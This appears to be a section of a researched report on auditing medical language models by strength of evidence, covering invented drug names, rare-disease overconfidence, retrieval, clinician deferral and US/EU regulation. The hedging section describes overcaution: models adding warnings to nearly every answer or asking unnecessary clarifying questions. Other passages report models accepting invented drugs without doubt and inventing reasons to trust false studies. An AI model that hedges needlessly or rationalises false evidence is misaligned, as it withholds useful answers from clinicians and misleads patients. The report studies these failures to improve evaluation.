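The answer key is also a problem. About 96% of the graded claims came from reports of single trials, and their grades came from an automatic estimate of each trial's risk of bias relative to other trials in the collection. A trial in the top band received a grade of moderate, and one in the bottom band received very low. The models saw only a sentence stating the finding, without the trial's design or size, so even an expert might have done badly with the same information.

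The study is therefore good evidence against trusting these models' ratings of isolated claims, but it doesn't show that models can't judge evidence they are given. It also included no commercial models. An auditor could run a fairer test with the MedEvidence questions by giving a model the studies and asking it to rate the certainty of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues recorded reviewers' GRADE ratings for these questions where available.

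### Invented drugs with plausible names

Drug names often end in a suffix that shows the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names with these suffixes, such as "dimicillin". They asked ten models questions about the invented drugs, such as whether one was effective for a particular condition. As controls, they used real drugs and nonsense names with no real suffix. Models more often treated an invented drug as real when its name had a real suffix.

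For three of the models, the researchers also checked whether the replies that accepted a drug as real expressed any doubt. The table shows the share that expressed none.

| Model | Invented drug with a real suffix | Nonsense name | Real drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.2% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Meditron3-7B (medical model) | 66.4% | 71.0% | 58.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72.9% | 66.2% | 71.7% |

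Mo and colleagues summarise the results for fake and nonsense drugs as 66–98%, although their detailed figures imply 100% for Gemini on nonsense names. These percentages leave out replies that rejected the drug, so they don't show how often a model accepted one as real. A model would still score 100% if it accepted only a few of the names but never expressed doubt about those.

More worryingly, all three models expressed doubt at least slightly more often about real drugs than about invented ones with a real suffix. A user who took doubt as a warning sign would have trusted those invented drugs more.

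The risk is similar for real drugs with thin evidence. OLMo's multiple-choice answers tended to depend more on the suffix when a drug appeared less often in its training text. Guessing a drug's class from its name is reasonable if the answer makes clear that it is a guess, but the models' answers rarely did. OLMo also attributed the mechanisms of naphazoline to antazoline, a different drug with the same ending. The earlier pair of questions about semaglutide and orforglipron can reveal the same kind of mistake.

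### Overconfidence on ultra-rare diseases

In the appendix to their rare-disease study, Jiang and colleagues measured how the confidence of small open models changes with the prevalence of the disease. Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly diagnosed about 41% of less-rare cases and 4% of ultra-rare ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.42 to 0.73. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was roughly 83% on less-rare diseases and 77% on ultra-rare ones, a drop of about 6 percentage points while accuracy fell by about 37. These averages are approximate because, in the appendix, Jiang and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if its name was close enough, a looser rule than they used for the accuracy figures.

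On ultra-rare diseases, the same model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time (AUROC 0.905), although its confidence was far too high for both. A hospital could in principle correct the confidence scores using cases of ultra-rare disease. But the model gets so few of these cases right that using only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence would still be unsafe, even if the ranking were perfect.

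On ultra-rare diseases, the smallest models' confidence gave almost no information about which answers were right, a problem that correction can't fix. The AUROC was 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Token probabilities were even less dependable. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, their AUROC fell from 0.79 on less-rare diseases to 0.36 on ultra-rare ones. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones, so a rule that accepted only the most probable answers would have favoured wrong ones. Testing the rule only on less-rare diseases would not have revealed this problem.

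The appendix gives no ECE for the much larger DeepSeek-V4 models, so it doesn't show whether better models are less overconfident on ultra-rare diseases.

### When a model hedges everything

Developers can make a model sound less confident by training or instructing it to add warnings, but a warning on every answer is useless. Suppose one model adds warnings to 80% of the thin-evidence questions in the earlier example and 10% of the others. Of its 170 warnings, 47% are on thin-evidence questions. A second model adds warnings to 95% of the thin-evidence questions and 85% of the others. Only 11% of its 860 warnings are on thin-evidence questions, which make up 10% of the whole test.

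On a test of only thin-evidence questions, the second model would look better because it would warn on 95% of them, compared with 80% for the first. The auditor therefore also has to include well-evidenced questions and count unnecessary warnings on them as errors.

Researchers seem to have studied excessive hedging in medical answers much less than overconfidence, but there are signs of it in other tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench. ffrench-Constant and colleagues reasonably consider underconfidence on unknowable questions preferable to overconfidence in most uses. But if a model is underconfident on questions it can answer, a hospital that checks every low-confidence answer will waste time on correct ones.

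Attempts to make models more cautious need the same check. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that encourages models to express doubt and ask for missing information. With BODHI, one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question rose from under 8% to 97%, and another's rose from zero to about 74%. These are large improvements on invented cases, but the article does not report how often the models asked unnecessary questions, and a model that asked for more information every time could also score close to 97%.

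The quality of a warning matters as well as its frequency. The clinical-reasoning rubric by Jiang and colleagues (a different team from the rare-disease study) gives only two points out of five for generic advice such as "please consult a doctor". An answer that names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets three. An answer gets all five only if it separates what is established, probable, possible and unresolved.

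Zolpidem would make a good test case because a model should state the labelled dose for women confidently but hedge on the disputed crash risk. Hedging on both would match the evidence as poorly as hedging on neither.

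## Acting on an audit: retrieval, deferral, disclosure and law

If an audit shows that a model is less reliable where evidence is thin, a hospital can give the model a search tool, defer some questions to a clinician, or tell users where the model is weak. Search helps most when the answer exists but few documents contain it. Deferral can catch other kinds of error, but it can also change how clinicians treat patients.

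### Retrieval when few documents hold the answer

The strongest recent result in favour of retrieval comes from *When Cases Get Rare* (2026). Lee, Zhang and colleagues built 639 questions from rarely cited case reports about patients whose care fell outside standard guidelines. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly on its own and up to 82% when given case reports found by search.

These were favourable conditions, because the searchable collection of 53,617 reports included the source of every question. Even so, most search methods ranked that source first less than half the time. The models also made many errors when given the right report. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task than the question asked for, such as recommending several treatments instead of the next step.

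An answer in this test is correct if it matches the step that doctors took in one case report. A single case is very weak evidence, so the test shows that retrieval helps a model find rare text, but not that the resulting advice is good. Only 11 of the questions concern obstetrics and gynaecology.

Search can also miss the answer. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a program shortlists rare diseases for a patient and a language model reorders the list. For 30% of 340 patients, the program's top 30 did not include the right diagnosis, so the model could not choose it. This happened for 51% of the 88 patients with autoimmune or rheumatic diseases and about 23% of the others. The program searches by gene, which suits diseases caused by one faulty gene. A search tool can therefore have weak areas of its own that an audit of the model alone won't find.

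Retrieval can make a model's answers worse if the search is poor. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Only 22% of the passages ranked in the top 16 were relevant, and retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by up to 6%. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query raised GPT-4o's scores on two hard exam datasets by 3.4% and 6.6%. Both models are old, but a hospital that connects a newer one to a poor search tool could have the same problem.

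Retrieval also does not supply judgement. The system in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) flagged every patient who had a medication problem, but fewer than half of its outputs were fully correct. Errors in reasoning about the patient's context outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

An auditor can measure how much a better search would help by running the same questions without documents, with the system's own search, and with the right document chosen by hand. Suppose the error rates are 30%, 20% and 8%. A perfect search would cut the error rate by at most another 12 points, and the remaining 8 points come from how the model uses the document.

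### Documents that are weak, conflicting or false

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, along with web pages that supported the right answer, the wrong answer or both.

| Pages supplied | Average accuracy | Average calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.15 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.06 |
| Correct page, then false page | 82.5% | 0.08 |
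| False page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.17 |
| False page only | 42.5% | 0.46 |

False pages hurt the models' answers far more than correct pages helped them. When the models had both pages, reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of their answers, depending on the model. Larger models may be less affected by false pages, but an auditor can easily check by running each question with the documents in both orders.

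In a January 2026 study of counterfactual evidence, Mo and colleagues replaced real treatments with household objects and poisons. The results show how strongly supplied studies can override a model's existing knowledge. When the studies reported results for a poison, up to 80% of the models' explanations showed no sign that anything was wrong. Some models invented a reason to accept the studies. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

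The researchers tried two fixes on two small models. They had another model flag implausible evidence, and they showed each model the answer it had given without seeing any studies. Both fixes made the models express slightly more uncertainty, but the models still tended to follow the studies.

A patient who asks a chatbot about a treatment wants to know whether it works, so a good answer based on a study that is not credible would report the result and warn the patient about the study. The questions in this test, however, were about what the supplied studies showed, so a model that reported their result arguably answered the question. Mo and colleagues accept that it is unclear how closely a model should stick to a document. To check whether a system gives such warnings, an auditor can plant a few false or retracted papers in a test copy of the search collection and count the answers that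 repeat them without a warning.

Genuine but weak studies are a more common problem. The models that Tayebi Arasteh tested could not grade isolated claims, so a hospital could attach reviewers' GRADE ratings to the documents instead of relying on the model's judgement. This would be cheap, but it needs testing. Polzak and colleagues found that accuracy on MedEvidence generally fell as the studies got longer, so supplying more text may not help.

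### Choosing which questions go to a clinician

A hospital should accept a model's answer when the expected harm from the model's errors is smaller than the expected harm from the clinician's errors plus the cost of the clinician's time. If *p* is the model's chance of being right, *q* is the clinician's, *L* is the harm from a wrong answer and *d* is the cost of asking the clinician, the hospital should accept when:

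(1 − p) × L < (1 − q) × L + d, or p > q − d/L

Suppose a clinician is right 90% of the time and the hospital considers asking one a twentieth as bad as a wrong answer. The hospital should then accept the AI's answer when it has more than an 85% chance of being right. If the only clinician available is a generalist who would be right about an ultra-rare disease 50% of the time, the threshold falls to 45%. Deferral is much more useful if the question goes to a specialist.

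Here *p* must be the model's measured accuracy, not its stated confidence. If a hospital accepted every answer with at least 80% stated confidence, the invented model in the previous section would answer all the thin-evidence questions and get half of them wrong. The auditor should therefore set a threshold for each stratum, using questions kept separate from the final test. If no threshold is safe enough, the hospital can send every question in that stratum to clinicians.

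A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy when the search returns false information. When Han and colleagues gave models only a false page, the most confident quarter of answers was 2.1 points less accurate than the full set. They then trained a second program to predict which answers were confidently wrong. With false pages, the quarter of answers this program accepted was 33 points more accurate than the quarter selected by confidence alone. But they trained the program separately for each arrangement of pages, so a hospital would need to know in advance that the page was false to choose the right version. A version trained on other arrangements did no better than chance with false pages.

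If a model's confidence is well calibrated, the system will mostly defer questions about patients for whom the evidence is thin. Suppose it defers 10% of questions about other adults and 60% of those about pregnant patients. Pregnant patients benefit if a specialist replies the same day, but if the reply takes two weeks, they get slower service than everyone else. An overconfident model defers too few questions about these patients and gives them more wrong answers. The hospital should track the share of deferred questions, the waiting time and the error rate among accepted answers in each stratum.

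### How withholding an answer affects clinicians

Such calculations assume that a clinician who receives no answer from the AI will decide as they would without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI system estimated the chance that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

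| What the clinician saw | Treatment decisions that were correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments patients needed. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or paid more attention to conditions with a visible prediction.

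The study used short written cases and an AI that was not a language model. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. But the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and few correct ones. A real system would show some wrong predictions.

If the effect is real, it would mostly affect the patients for whom a system defers most often. Suppose withholding a prediction raises the chance of missing a needed treatment by 11 percentage points, as in the study. At the deferral rates in the earlier example, clinicians would miss about 7 more needed treatments per 100 among pregnant patients and 1 more per 100 among other adults. They might miss fewer if the message were clearer, for example "The system has not assessed heart failure because there are few studies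 in pregnancy. Please assess it yourself." A hospital should test the wording on its own staff before relying on it.

### A one-page report

Clinicians can act on an audit only if they can see where the model is weak. The results for each stratum fit on one page, as in this invented example about medicines.

| Stratum | Questions | Error rate (95% interval) | Stated confidence minus accuracy | Who wrote the key |
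|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-pregnant adults | 200 | 9% (5–13%) | +1 point | Two hospital pharmacists |
| Pregnancy, drugs with more than 1,000 recorded exposures | 200 | 10% (6–14%) | +2 points | Two teratology specialists |
| Pregnancy, the rest | 200 | 22% (16–28%) | +15 points | Two teratology specialists |

A clinician can see from this page that the model does about as well in pregnancy as elsewhere if the drug is well studied, but that its answers about less-studied drugs need checking. A single error rate for pregnancy (16%) would hide this difference. The page should also give the model's version, the date of the answer key, whether search was on, and how many other subgroups the auditor tested. For medicines in pregnancy, it should report false reassurance and false alarms separately.

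The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus published in 2024, cover part of what the one-page report contains. They advise dataset owners to document who is in their data and who is missing from it, and developers to identify groups at risk of worse performance and report results for them. Because the recommendations concern groups of patients, a developer could follow them by publishing a single figure for pregnancy. The one-page report also states how strong the evidence is and who wrote the answer key.

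Developers' documents are further from this format. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported scores on HealthBench but did not break them down by the strength of the medical evidence. A hospital that wants such figures will usually have to produce them itself or make them a condition of purchase.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main US and EU rules requires developers or hospitals to report results by the strength of the evidence. The EU comes closest to requiring results by patient group.

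| Rules | Are subgroup results required? | Do the rules cover a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | No | Only when a covered health provider uses it to support care |
| FDA device rules and decision-support guidance | Not in the decision-support guidance | Probably not, unless its maker intends it for medical use |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Where appropriate, once the rules apply | Usually not, unless its maker intends it for a high-risk use |

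Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulation *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* bars these programmes from using such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They also have an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure those traits. The definition covers any tool that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A chatbot that a hospital doctor consults about a patient can count, but one that a patient uses alone at home does not.

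The duty to identify risky tools depends on their inputs, not their error rates. It may cover a tool that uses the patient's sex and works equally well for everyone, but not one that makes more errors for women without using sex as an input. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to the second tool. Protection extends to pregnancy and related conditions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination*, but a rare disease is protected only if it counts as a disability.

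These duties have applied since May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and in June 2026 the health department announced that it would not enforce them, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The other provisions remain in force, but it is uncertain how strictly the department will enforce them. The American College of Radiology pointed this out after the department reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website.

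**FDA rules** apply to software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and in January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised interpretation of the exemption (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026)). To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images, among other conditions, and clinicians should be able to understand the reasons for its recommendations. The FDA will also ease enforcement for some tools that give clinicians a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

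Software that supports patients' decisions is generally regulated as a medical device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. But whether software is legally a device depends on its intended use, so a company that sells a general chatbot and disclaims medical use is probably outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies report the performance of AI devices by subgroup, but such guidance is not binding.

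The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health. The instructions for use must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people, where appropriate. Most AI medical devices are high-risk because an outside body has to assess them, but some simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not be, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

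The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, postponing these duties until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as emergency triage software. Stand-alone systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A pending revision of the EU's medical device rules could reduce the Act's role for devices.

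The amendment already helps auditors by allowing more developers, and organisations that use AI, to process sensitive data such as health records to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. Orrick notes that it doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

### When to repeat an audit

**A new model version** needs to be tested again in full, because an update can improve the overall score while making one stratum worse. Suppose the old version got 40 of 200 questions with thin evidence wrong. On the same questions, the new version fixes 10 of those errors but makes 14 new ones, for a total of 44. The error rate has risen by 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to +7, so the auditor can't tell whether the new version is worse. Some questions should stay private, since a developer may train the next version on published ones.

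**A change in medical guidance** usually requires less work. The auditor updates the affected answers in the key and reruns those questions. The hospital should also remove or clearly date old documents in the search collection. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested models on questions about medicines using research from different years, and found that contradictions between similar abstracts made answers less accurate. The new US labels for hormone therapy, approved in February 2026, would have been a reason to repeat part of an audit, and the first interim report from orforglipron's pregnancy registry will be another.

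**A change in the patients** may not require new tests if the strata still describe them well. The auditor can multiply each stratum's error rate by its new share of questions and add the results. In the invented report, suppose the model answers only questions about pregnancy, and the share about the less-studied drugs rises from 10% to 40%. The expected error rate then rises from 11.2% to 14.8%.

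**A change in who uses the tool** requires new tests. In an exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues found that a deferral message raised missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had not used decision-support tools before, but by 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so experience may not explain the gap. If a hospital opens a clinicians' tool to patients, the auditor should rerun the test with questions in patients' own words, and the hospital should check whether the tool now counts as a medical device.
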